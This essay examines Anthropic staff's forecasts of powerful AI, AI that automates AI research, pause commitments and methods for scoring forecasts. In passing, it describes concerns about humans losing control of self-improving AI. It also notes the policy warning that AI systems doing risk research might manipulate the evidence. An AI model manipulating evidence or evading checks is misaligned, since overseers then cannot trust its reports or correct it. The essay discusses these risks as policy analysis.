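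Kaplan's window implies a rough earliest date for powerful AI, but no latest date. If Redwood Research is right that powerful AI could do the research, its arrival would force the decision if nothing had forced it earlier. Anyone who expects the decision no earlier than 2027 therefore shouldn't expect powerful AI before 2027 either, which fits badly with the "late 2026" in Anthropic's official forecast. Kaplan probably expects the decision and the arrival of powerful AI to be close together, given what he says about white-collar work, but that is a separate forecast and could be wrong even if the window is right.

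### The two risks and the case for involving governments

Kaplan told Booth that he was optimistic about keeping AI aligned with human interests up to the level of human intelligence, and worried about what happens beyond it. There is good reason to draw the line there, because people can check the work of a system about as capable as they are, at least with effort. Once that system designs a more capable one, which designs the next, people increasingly depend on what the AI tells them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, similarly warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

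Kaplan describes two risks, loss of control and misuse by whoever holds the system. Solving the first could make the second worse, because an AI that does exactly what its operator wants would give that operator a better research staff than anyone else's, with no employees who might refuse an order. Better alignment techniques can't determine who the operator should be.

This is a strong argument for bringing in people from outside the companies, and Kaplan urged governments and society to engage with the decision before it has to be made. Early engagement makes sense because the interview appeared 13 months before his 2027–2030 window opens, and major laws often take longer than that to pass. A government that first learns of the choice when a company is ready to act would have to accept the company's decision or intervene in a hurry.

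But a government that held the system could also misuse it, and governments racing each other have much the same reasons to go ahead as companies do. Kaplan's two risks are therefore a stronger reason to involve several governments early than to hand the decision to one.

### One decision or many small ones?

Companies have so far handed research to AI a little at a time, though "the biggest decision" sounds like a single yes or no. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on its progress towards self-improving AI, Anthropic says it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems". Until 2023 its staff wrote code and documents themselves. Then they copied snippets from chatbots, and later let AI agents edit whole files. Now agents run code and pass hours of work to other agents. Anthropic labels the next stage "Closing the loop" and dates it "20XX?".

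Each of these steps looks like an ordinary choice of tools, and the remaining steps could too. Building a frontier model takes people who work on theory, code, large computer systems, data and safety. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* points out that AI can take over some of these jobs, and some tasks within each job, sooner than others. A programmer may stop writing code long before an AI can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. If a team hands over the last human task in 2029, it will be deciding only about that task, and nobody will ever have decided whether AI should do all of the work.

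Human checking can decline in the same way, even while an engineer still formally approves the code. Anthropic says that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. An engineer who spends as many hours on checking as before can spend only an eighth as long on each line. AI can help with the checking, but then people have handed over part of that work too.

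The best reply to this is that someone has to approve the money and reserve the chips to train a frontier model, and that person can refuse. Companies can also set thresholds in advance at which they must stop and think, such as Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what development may follow. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it.

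Companies have also shown that they can stop. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training after a series of safety incidents. But both companies were responding to incidents that had already happened, and a slow handover of research to AI may not cause one.

So people can stop a training run, but it's less clear that these approvals would address what worries Kaplan. An executive who approves a run decides whether the company builds a model, but may not decide how much of the design work people should do. Anthropic's two-years-in-one threshold measures speed, so the company could hand all of the research to AI without crossing it if progress stayed slow enough.

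Anthropic comes closest to addressing Kaplan's question in its rules on models it uses internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". It must cover these models in its risk reports and publish a discussion of any new one within 30 days of determining that the rules apply to it. Someone inside the company would presumably have approved the model's use, but outsiders could learn of it only afterwards.

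People will probably have a choice, but a few executives will make it through many separate approvals, which isn't much like humanity deciding. A company could make it more like the decision Kaplan describes by stating in advance which step counts as the decision. That step might be the first large training run in which no person chose the experiments or checked the results, and the company could commit to asking somebody outside before taking it.

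### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Twelve weeks after the Guardian interview, it dropped that commitment and made its refusal depend on what its rivals did. The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

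Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
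- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Under the new policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a rival is close behind with weaker safeguards. Anthropic thought this situation likely enough to rewrite the policy for it, and it is also where Kaplan's decision would be hardest. Under the old policy, Anthropic had at least said in advance that it would not go ahead unless its safeguards were good enough.

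The company's argument has some merit, because one company's refusal doesn't stop another from letting its AI train itself. But every rival can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will be the first to hold back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so players break any promise to hold back unless somebody enforces it.

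Anthropic's remaining promises fit a more hopeful model that game theorists call an assurance game. Each player would rather hold back as long as the others do, so the players mainly lack a reliable way to check on each other. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has those preferences. It judges for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, which gives it wide discretion to conclude that neither promise applies.

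In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports two critical responses. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, thought that Anthropic was talking up "an option they don't actually plan to take" before selling shares to the public. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, complained that the company warned of disaster and then raced ahead anyway. Marcus is right that Anthropic gave up very little by asking for the option. But the proposal is at least consistent with the February policy, since a company that will pause only if others do needs a way to coordinate a pause.

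### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a similar request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Kaplan is third on the list of signatories, which also includes Clark, Mann, Olah and Dario Amodei.

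More people signed from Anthropic than from any other company. On the day of publication, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the public list as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 533 people from Anthropic among its 1,134 signatories (47%), compared with 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Palazzolo estimated in May that Anthropic had about 3,000 employees. If that was still true, nearly 18% of them had signed by the end of the first day. The final share may be higher, because the letter had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, when Willison, a software developer, mentioned it on his blog.

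Not everyone who signed the letter necessarily has short timelines. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, takes the letter as unmistakable evidence that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon. But the same post explains that people with quite different views could sign because the letter asked for preparations and did not call for a slowdown now. Someone who gives fully automated AI research only a 10% chance by 2030 might still want a way to slow it down. The letter also contains no dates, so we can't tell from Kaplan's signature whether he has changed his own.

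Five months before his 2027–2030 window opens, Kaplan signed a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the AI frontier. This bears on the other half of his forecast, the decision whether to let AI train itself. If the statement is right, individual companies can refuse, but they have no dependable way to all refuse together.

Companies have since become more willing to talk about slowing down. OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. In September several major developers backed a call by Amodei to slow frontier development, though policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. If AI becomes able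 to do the research before governments and companies have built the tools, humanity may not get to make the decision Kaplan describes, even if he is right about the capability.

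## Ben Mann and other staff who expect the change by about 2028

Unlike Kaplan, who gave no odds for when AI will be able to improve itself, Ben Mann has given odds for superintelligence, though he took them largely from other people. In the opening clip of a July 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, he put the "50th percentile chance of hitting some kind of super intelligence" at about 2028, according to the transcript, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025).

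His full answer, later in the interview, was vaguer. He said he mostly deferred to "the superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and that their date was now about 2028. He concluded that an even chance of superintelligence "in just a small handful of years" was "probably reasonable". The clip seems to join parts of the two remarks. A small handful of years from July 2025 could mean 2028 or 2030.

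According to the transcript, Mann called the forecast Metaculus, which is a website that pools people's predictions. But he also joked that the forecasters kept a name that no longer matched their date because they had already bought the domain. The joke only fits AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI*, a set of notes on the episode, also gives AI 2027 as the basis for his date.

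Mann had discussed the same date five weeks earlier on No Priors, a podcast hosted by the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil. The episode page, No Priors' *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025), lists economic Turing tests among the topics and links to AI 2027. Mann probably took his forecast from AI 2027 in both interviews, so treating the two as separate forecasts of 2028 would count one forecast twice. His view is still some evidence for the date, because he is a founder who can see unreleased models and he finds it credible.

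Others have also repeated the forecast with more confidence than Mann expressed. The episode page for the July interview, Lenny's Podcast's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, says that AGI is "likely coming by 2027-2028". Mann had given even odds, and his forecast was for something he called superintelligence.

### Why Mann finds 2028 plausible

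Mann's main reason is that scaling still works. A language model's errors fall predictably as developers train it with more computing power, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Mann said these laws had held across about 15 orders of magnitude, which surprised him because many laws of physics don't hold over such a wide range.

He added that continuing the trend had required a change of method. Developers used to rely on training models to predict text, and now they also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Mann compared this to the chip industry, where he thinks transistor density now matters less than how much computing power fits in a data centre. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the trend a weaker basis for predicting a date, because a trend is hard to refute if people can redefine it when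 it slows down.

Scaling laws also don't show how low a model's errors must be before it can hold a job. Buteau's *Lessons from Ben Mann* reports from the No Priors interview that Anthropic plans its training runs using scaling trends and the chips it will have, but still has to evaluate the finished model.

Mann also argued that progress was accelerating, since companies now release models every one to three months instead of once a year. This is weak evidence, because a company can spread the same year's improvement over more releases. Frequent releases do help explain why each new model can look like a small step, which was Mann's answer to people who thought AI had plateaued.

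His last reason was investment. He put the industry's capital spending at around $300 billion a year and said it was roughly doubling annually, which would bring it to $1.2 trillion in 2027. Outsiders can check this part of the argument fairly easily because companies have to plan data centres and power supplies well ahead. But it only covers how much computing power companies will have, and Mann needs the scaling laws to argue that this computing power will lead to superintelligence.

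Mann said that ten years earlier any such date would have been "completely made up", because nobody had scaling laws. He is probably right that forecasters know more now, but they may still not know enough to choose between 2028 and 2035. He seems sincere. He told the host that in a normal era he might have lined up his three-year-old daughter for a top school and extracurricular activities, but that he no longer thought any of it would matter.

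### The economic Turing test

Mann tends to avoid the term AGI and prefers "transformative AI", which he measures with the economic Turing test. He says he didn't invent it. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should try to pass as a person in a written conversation. Here it has to pass as an employee:

1. An employer takes on an agent for a particular job for one to three months, without knowing whether it is a person or a machine.
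2. The employer then decides whether to hire it.
3. If the employer says yes and the agent turns out to be a machine, AI has passed the test for that job.
4. Somebody repeats this for a basket of jobs and adds up the ones that AI has passed, weighting each by pay. If they account for about 50% of the money, Mann would say that transformative AI has arrived.

Suppose the basket contains three jobs, with one worker in each.

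| Job | Yearly pay | Share of all pay |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | $150,000 | 52% |
| Nurse | $90,000 | 31% |
| Bookkeeper | $50,000 | 17% |

If employers would keep the AI only as a software engineer, it scores 52% and counts as transformative, even though it failed at the other two jobs. If they would keep it as a nurse and a bookkeeper but not as an engineer, it scores 48% and does not count as transformative.

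The score depends heavily on which jobs are in the basket. With two nurses for every engineer and bookkeeper, the AI that can only do engineering scores 39%. But any employer could tell software from a nurse on a hospital ward, so one might limit the basket to jobs that people can do remotely. The same AI would then score 75%. Mann said that the exact threshold doesn't matter much, but his definition also leaves open the choice of jobs, which can matter more than the threshold.

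Zvi's *You Better Mechanize* quotes an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that American workers are paid around $18 trillion a year in total. If the basket were the whole American economy, AI would have to pass in jobs that pay half that, about $9 trillion a year.

A bigger difficulty is that jobs and wages change once AI does part of the work. If AI engineers became so cheap that human engineers' pay fell to $60,000, the AI's score in the three-job example would drop from 52% to 30%, because engineering would make up a smaller share of total pay. The AI would be no less capable. Economists could avoid this by fixing the weights at an earlier year's wages, as they do for some price indices.

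The content of a job is harder to define, because it changes as AI takes over some of the work. Mann mentioned Fin, an AI agent sold by the software company Intercom, which he said settled 82% of customer service requests with no human involved. Staff could then spend their time on the harder requests. An AI that could do the old job well might fail at the new one, which consists of the requests that AI couldn't handle.

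The test also gives no credit for part of a job. An AI could do 80% of the work in every office and change the economy a great deal, yet score zero because no employer would keep it on alone. This could easily happen, because automating a task is much easier than automating a job, as Google's James Manyika explained in the Platformer interview series that includes *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. In the same series, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that the "last mile" of human labour will resist automation. A trial of one to three months could miss some of that last mile, such as learning over several years how a particular company works.

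When the host asked Mann to define superintelligence, he went back to this test. But an AI could pass it by being about as good as an acceptable employee, far below the best humans in nearly every field. His even odds for "some kind of" superintelligence may therefore be closer to a forecast of AGI.

He also suggested a second sign, world economic growth above 10% a year, compared with about 3% now. At 10%, the economy would double in around seven years instead of around 23. Mann expects the effects of superintelligence to take time to spread, so growth could reach 10% several years after AI passes the test. His forecast could therefore be scored differently depending on which sign is used, so it is better to choose one beforehand.

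### Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken on white-collar work

In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 conversation with Patel, two Anthropic researchers made a more confident forecast about a narrower event. Sholto Douglas worked on scaling up reinforcement learning, and Trenton Bricken worked on interpretability. Douglas said the world was almost guaranteed to get a "drop-in white collar worker", meaning an AI that could take over an office job much as a new employee would. He thought this was "very likely" within two years (by May 2027) and "almost overdetermined" within five (by May 2030).

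Douglas's main reason was that reinforcement learning had finally worked on language models. It works best when a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program's tests. Douglas thought that AI could reach the level of a human expert wherever developers could build a good feedback loop, though he said the evidence so far was conclusive only for competitive programming and mathematics. He saw no fundamental difference between writing software and doing other work on a computer, except that feedback loops for other work are slightly harder to build. He thought AI companies had made less progress on office work partly because they were short of people and coding was more valuable.

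Bricken argued that we should expect AI to take over white-collar tasks within five years even if progress "totally stalls" and developers have to teach it every task separately. Douglas agreed that current methods would be enough, given the right data, because collecting it costs very little compared with the salaries at stake.

The figures for American pay support his argument for common jobs. Workers in an occupation that accounts for 1% of total pay earn $180 billion a year, so a company could spend billions on training AI to do their work and still make a large profit. The argument is weaker for rare jobs. A thousand people earning $100,000 each make $100 million in total, and an AI company with more urgent priorities might not try to automate their work.

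Patel asked whether AI would be able to do his taxes. Douglas replied that it would if somebody at an AI company cared about it, and Patel objected that this wasn't a real prediction. Douglas then guessed that one person-month of effort would solve the problem. If that is typical, 10,000 such tasks would take 1,000 people ten months, which is well within five years. Whether he is right depends largely on whether office jobs divide into tasks that developers can list and teach.

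In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel doubts that AI companies expect models to learn on the job soon, because they would then have no need to build in skills such as making a consultant's slides. He takes their spending on such skills as a sign that models will continue to generalise poorly. He accepts that, for common skills, teaching a model once makes sense because it is more efficient than having the model relearn the skill for every customer.

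Patel's argument is a stronger objection to AGI arriving soon than to Bricken's claim, which was about what could happen without AGI. If Bricken is right, AI could take over most common office tasks by 2030 and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job. But a "drop-in" worker has to handle whatever the employer needs next, so Patel's objection is a serious problem for Douglas's two-year forecast.

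Douglas also has a financial interest in the idea. He and Patel invested in Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI, so both stand to gain if teaching AI one job at a time works. Ege Erdil, one of the company's founders, told Patel that he expected a drop-in replacement for remote workers around 2045. His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. They meant an AI that could do literally everything people do remotely, so their stricter definition explains part of the gap of nearly 20 years.

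### Which forecasts have fallen due

Douglas asked listeners to hold him to his shorter-range predictions, which makes it possible to check some of his reasoning before 2027.

| Due | Forecast | Confidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to May 2026 | Douglas: software agents do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work | "I really do think" | Right about the hours; right about the day for clear tasks that are easy to check |
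| May 2026 | Douglas: AI can apply three effects in a row in Photoshop, and can book flights | "Totally" | Hard to score, because he gave no success rate |
| End of 2026 | Douglas: AI reliably fills in receipts and company expense reports | "Absolutely" | Only just falling due |
| May 2027 | Douglas: a drop-in white-collar worker | "Very likely" | Open |
| About 2028 | Mann: "some kind of" superintelligence | 50% | Open |
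| May 2030 | Douglas: a drop-in white-collar worker | "Almost overdetermined" | Open |
| May 2030 | Bricken: AI does white-collar tasks even if AI progress stalls | Expects it | Open |

The software forecast did well. METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is in line with it, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* says that models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day. Progress was faster than some specialists expected. Ajeya Cotra, the METR forecaster whom Clark cited, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her January time-horizon forecast already seemed clearly too conservative.

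Most of this evidence comes from well-defined tasks. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she thought agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on some extremely well-specified tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds that agents do best when they can build software in small steps, and worse when the work needs clever ideas. OpenAI's results on its own research tasks are consistent with this. Douglas had said earlier that agents were good at work with a clear feedback loop and struggled when a task was "amorphous".

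Mann's figures for software at Anthropic are less reliable. In July 2025 he said that Claude was writing about 95% of the code and that "we write 10x more code or 20x more code". The two figures are consistent if people still write as much code by hand as before and that code makes up 5% to 10% of the total. But nearly a year later, in Odd Lots' *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (2026), Clark put the increase at only about eight times, and the company put Claude's share at around 80%. Mann may have been describing a single team. If he meant the whole company, he overstated how much of the engineering AI had taken over.

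There is less evidence about ordinary office work. Douglas didn't expect AI to do people's taxes "with a high degree of trust" by May 2026, and for the end of that year he again said it depended on whether anybody cared enough to train for it. He expected that by then an agent would be able to flag for its user the items it was unsure about, though he thought doing so consistently would be "somewhat tricky".

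He also said in May 2025 that AI had turned out slightly worse at using computers than he had expected a year earlier, though its progress in coding was roughly on track. His forecast of a drop-in worker by May 2027 depends more on computer use than on coding, since most office workers don't write software.

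## Staff who give later dates, wide ranges or no date

Douglas asked listeners to hold him to his dates. Some of his colleagues are more cautious. Their caution can mean three things, and only the first is clearly a prediction that AI will take longer. One forecaster may have a later median, such as 2035 instead of 2028. Another may share Mann's median but be much less sure of it, and so give more probability to both earlier and later years. A third may decline to name a date, which leaves open whether he has a median at all.

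Holden Karnofsky and Nicholas Carlini have both explained their uncertainty at length while working at Anthropic. Neither man's argument depends on a later median.

### Karnofsky: even odds of a sudden acceleration

Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic in 2025. He works on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy and on preparing for highly advanced AI, according to Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025). He told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he is married to Anthropic's president and is "not exactly a neutral party".

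In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky gave a 50% chance that, once AI could do AI research as well as people "on a per-mind basis", the following six to 12 months would bring at least as much AI progress as the previous several years.

This estimate can be combined with anyone's date. Clark gives a 60% chance that AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028. If that is roughly the event Karnofsky has in mind, the chance that it happens by then and sets off such a burst of progress is

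0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

or 30%. This is only a rough guide, because the two men describe the event differently.

Karnofsky reached 50% by weighing two arguments. He imagined an AI company with a few dozen star researchers that suddenly hires a million copies of them, all working faster than the originals. Sceptics expect little to change, because the company would have no more chips than before and researchers need chips to run experiments and train models. Karnofsky replied that AI companies clearly think more talent would speed them up, and pointed to the "crazy offers" Meta was making to researchers. A company with plenty of talent and too few chips could also reorganise so that its new researchers work on making models more efficient.

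Meta's offers show that one more star researcher was worth a lot when stars were scarce, but the millionth might add very little. Karnofsky partly conceded this, since he thought the shortage of chips could become the limit after some improvement. He also accepted that research gets harder as a field uses up its easy discoveries, which he used to explain why scientific progress hasn't sped up over the past 50 years despite enormous growth in the number of researchers. But he expected AI to add enough researchers to outweigh this effect.

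He also gave 50% to "a true explosion", meaning godlike superhuman intelligence within a year. This is a much stronger claim, because several years of ordinary progress might end well short of that. Both figures can be exactly right only if the burst almost always leads to superintelligence. "50/50" is probably his way of saying that he finds both sides persuasive.

Karnofsky wants people to prepare early because, if the burst happens, every other danger from AI "comes onto the table really fast" and nobody will have time to react. Even somebody who thinks an early date is unlikely therefore has a good reason to prepare. If a law takes two years to make and a government starts on it only when AI matches human researchers, the law could arrive a year after the systems it was meant to control.

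In his more hopeful scenario for the same period, a few months with human-level AI could yield "millions of person-years" of work, much of it on safety. A million copies working at human speed would produce only 250,000 person-years in three months, so this scenario requires more copies or much faster ones. People would also have to work out beforehand what to ask the copies to do.

Karnofsky also suggested a way to plan without a date. When people say something must happen once AGI arrives, he asks them to commit to doing it once AI can do AI research, because that is easier to measure. To measure AI's ability in robotics research, someone would have to keep trying hard to get good results from it, and he didn't think anyone was doing so. AI companies already do this every day in AI research. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic partly supports him. METR could estimate the pace of progress from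 the company's data, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

A commitment like this works best for steps that people can take quickly. Anyone who needs two years to prepare has to start before AI can do the research, so they still have to guess when that will be.

### Carlini: a plateau or almost anything

Carlini, a security researcher, argued for "very wide error bars" in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) the week before he joined Anthropic. Eight months later, in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), the written version of a keynote to language-model researchers, he still said he didn't know "which future we're headed towards". He found it plausible that progress might stall in the coming years, and also that models might be able to do almost anything within a small number of years.

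He used an extreme version of each future to show how much it affects which dangers researchers should work on. If language models were certain to plateau within about a year, he would advise researchers not to work on the more speculative dangers. If models could do any task a person can within two years, including nursing and construction work, focusing on those dangers would make much more sense.

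Carlini thought AI 2027, the scenario from which Mann probably took his date, was "quite unlikely" but coherent. He could think this without rejecting 2028, because a scenario that detailed is unlikely to come true in full even if its date is about right.

Some of Carlini's evidence is the kind that Clark uses. On GPQA, a test of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the best models' scores rose from 55% to 92% in about a year. Carlini doubts that the test measures "graduate-level" ability, partly because its questions were written for people and may not test a language model well. He was still impressed that the error rate had fallen almost sixfold, from 45% to 8%. He uses trends like this to argue that people should be ready to change their minds, whereas Clark uses them to support a date. Carlini's conclusion is easier to defend, because a steep trend shows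 how fast models have improved but can't rule out a plateau next year.

In the same essay, he was less hesitant about his own field, where he expected models to be able to find and exploit previously unknown security flaws "soon".

Carlini's range included a plateau within a year, which now looks less likely than it did in November 2025. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Models could still plateau later, and the two years in his fast scenario run until November 2027.

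Carlini's work covers both possibilities. He was spending about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction, and he thought that progress on any of the harms helps with the others for now, though he expects this might change. For example, some people who fear extinction would like every computer chip to report what it is computing to a government authority. Carlini thinks this would be entirely reasonable for somebody who believes AI will kill everyone, but it would be a terrible loss of privacy if AI is about to plateau. A government choosing whether to do it would need to decide how likely each future is, because it couldn't just prepare for both.

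### The same median with a wider spread

These invented forecasts show how much a median can leave out. Each gives the chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of the year shown.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2029 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: median 2029, fairly sure | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Ben: median 2029, very unsure | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Carol: median 2035, very unsure | 12% | 20% | 50% |

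Anna and Ben would both answer "2029" if a journalist asked when AI will arrive. But Ben's probability that it arrives by the end of 2027 is two and a half times Anna's, and his probability that it arrives after 2035 is six times hers.

Suppose a government could spend an extra $15 billion to have its defences ready at the start of 2027 instead of the start of 2028. If AI arrives during 2027 and the defences aren't ready, it will do $100 billion of damage that they would have prevented. Assume that AI won't arrive before 2027, so the table's 2027 column gives the chance that it arrives that year. Anna then expects the extra spending to prevent $10 billion of damage, which is less than it costs. Ben expects it to prevent $25 billion, so he would pay.

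Ben also has more reason than Anna to keep slow projects going. He thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of 2035, so a ten-year research programme or a medical degree seems more worthwhile to him than to her.

Carol's median is six years later than Anna's, yet she gives a slightly higher chance of arrival by the end of 2027. Anna is the least worried of the three about the next year or so, though a planner who ranked them by their medians would pick Carol.

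### Can anyone test a wide range?

One objection to wide ranges is that they can never be proved wrong. Unlike Clark, who could be proved wrong, Carlini can say he took the possibility seriously whether AI stalls or transforms the economy by 2028.

The objection is partly right when a forecaster gives no probabilities, since "both are plausible" could mean 50% each or 5% each. Anna and Ben give probabilities, but we would still learn little from a single outcome about which of them is the better forecaster. If AI arrives by the end of 2027, the evidence favours Ben by 2.5 to one (25% divided by 10%), and if it doesn't, the evidence favours Anna by only 1.2 to one (90% divided by 75%).

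It takes many questions to show which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose Anna gives a 10% chance, and Ben a 25% chance, to each of 40 unrelated events. Anna expects about four of them to happen and Ben expects about ten. If four happen, the evidence favours Anna by about 18 to one.

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlini set up a test of this kind. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he asked readers 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. Readers answered each question with a range they were 90% sure would contain the correct answer. He reported on their answers in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025).

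It was too early to grade the answers, but Carlini could already see that many would be wrong. One question asked what share of the human participants in a programming contest the best AI would beat. The readers' ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them could contain any possible answer. If everyone had judged their own uncertainty well, about 90% of the ranges would have contained the correct one. Carlini found the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad.

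A reader with well-judged ranges should get about 27 of the 30 right. If the questions were unrelated, she would have less than a 3% chance of missing seven or more, so seven misses would be good evidence of overconfidence. But questions about AI are related, and one surprising year could push a dozen answers outside her ranges at once, so seven misses are weaker evidence than they seem.

A reader could also cheat by always answering "between 0% and 100%". Statisticians prevent this by penalizing wide ranges. One standard rule for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the answer falls outside it, and the lowest score wins. On the contest question, a range of 0 to 100 always scores 100. A range of 80 to 95 scores 15 if the answer is 90, and 95 if the answer is 99 (15 for the width, plus 20 times 4). Widening a range makes a miss less likely but adds to the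 score, so a forecaster does best by giving the range she actually believes.

So wide ranges can be tested if the forecaster writes them down as numbers and answers enough questions. Good scores on forecasts about contests and laundry robots wouldn't prove that she is right about transformative AI, which will arrive at most once and may not resemble anything she has forecast before. But they would be a better reason to trust her than how confident she sounds.

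In his November 2025 essay, Carlini also recommended writing if-then statements in advance to stay honest. His example was that he might support releasing models openly as long as they can't easily help somebody make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. Such a statement doesn't test a forecast, but it makes it harder for him to change his threshold after a model crosses it.

### Founders who question the term or haven't given a date

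Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, questions whether forecasting AGI is still useful. "AGI is such a funny term", she told CNBC in an interview covered in Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). She said AI had already surpassed people by some definitions, most clearly in coding. According to Briefly's *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated*, she also said that Claude still couldn't do many things people can, and that the idea of AGI was perhaps "just outdated".

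She has a point, because if AI is far better than most people at programming and much worse at running a project for a year, there may be no single day on which it becomes "as capable as a human". But some dates can still be meaningful. Mann also avoids the term "AGI", and he replaced it with a test that AI can pass or fail. Her remarks are also compatible with any timeline, since people who expect superintelligence next year and people who expect it in 2060 could both think "AGI" is a bad name for it.

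Daniela Amodei was more directly cautious about the pace of progress when she talked to CNBC, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*. She said that every year Anthropic's team had thought the pace couldn't last, and it had, but that this might not continue and the company could be wrong. Her caution fits Anthropic's official forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 if, as Redwood Research assumed, the company meant about a 50% chance. It would be much harder to reconcile with the firmer statement that powerful AI "will be built" by January 2029.

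Daniela Amodei also expects some delay between better models and their use at work. Companies can be slow to buy AI, change how their staff work, and decide what they want it for. If Kaplan was predicting when AI will actually be doing white-collar work, these "human reasons" could push his date back by years without affecting Clark's date for AI that can build its own successor.

What the other founders have signed or co-written is not a reliable guide to their timelines. Chris Olah's signature on *Pacing the Frontier* is no more informative about dates than Kaplan's. Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Daniela Amodei also co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), an early Anthropic paper that doesn't forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Clark, Kaplan and Mann co-wrote it too, and they have since made quite different predictions.

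## How far the forecasts agree: public statements and staff surveys

People at Anthropic who give dates mostly name years between 2027 and 2030, but they are dating different events, so the similar years don't show that they agree. The table lists their main forecasts and the company's official one. The last column shows whether each is comparable with Clark's, which is the most precise.

| Who | Said in | Event | Date forecast | Probability | Comparable with Clark's? |
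|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None given | Yes, if powerful AI can do all AI research |
| Kaplan | April 2025 | Human-level AI | April 2027 to April 2028 | Likely | Only if "human-level" covers AI research |
| Douglas | May 2025 | Drop-in white-collar worker | May 2027; May 2030 | "Very likely"; "almost overdetermined" | No, different event |
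| Bricken | May 2025 | AI does white-collar tasks even if progress stalls | May 2030 | None given | No, different event |
| Mann | July 2025 | "Some kind of" superintelligence | About 2028 | 50% | Only if he means more than his economic Turing test |
| Karnofsky | July 2025 | A burst of progress once AI matches human researchers | Six to 12 months after it does | 50% | No, it has no calendar date |
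| Kaplan | December 2025 | AI does most white-collar work | December 2027 to December 2028 | None given | No, different event |
| Kaplan | December 2025 | People decide whether AI may train itself | 2027 to 2030 | "Could come" | No, it dates a human decision |
| Kaplan | January 2026 | AI largely replaces theoretical physicists | About January 2029 | 50% | No, different event |
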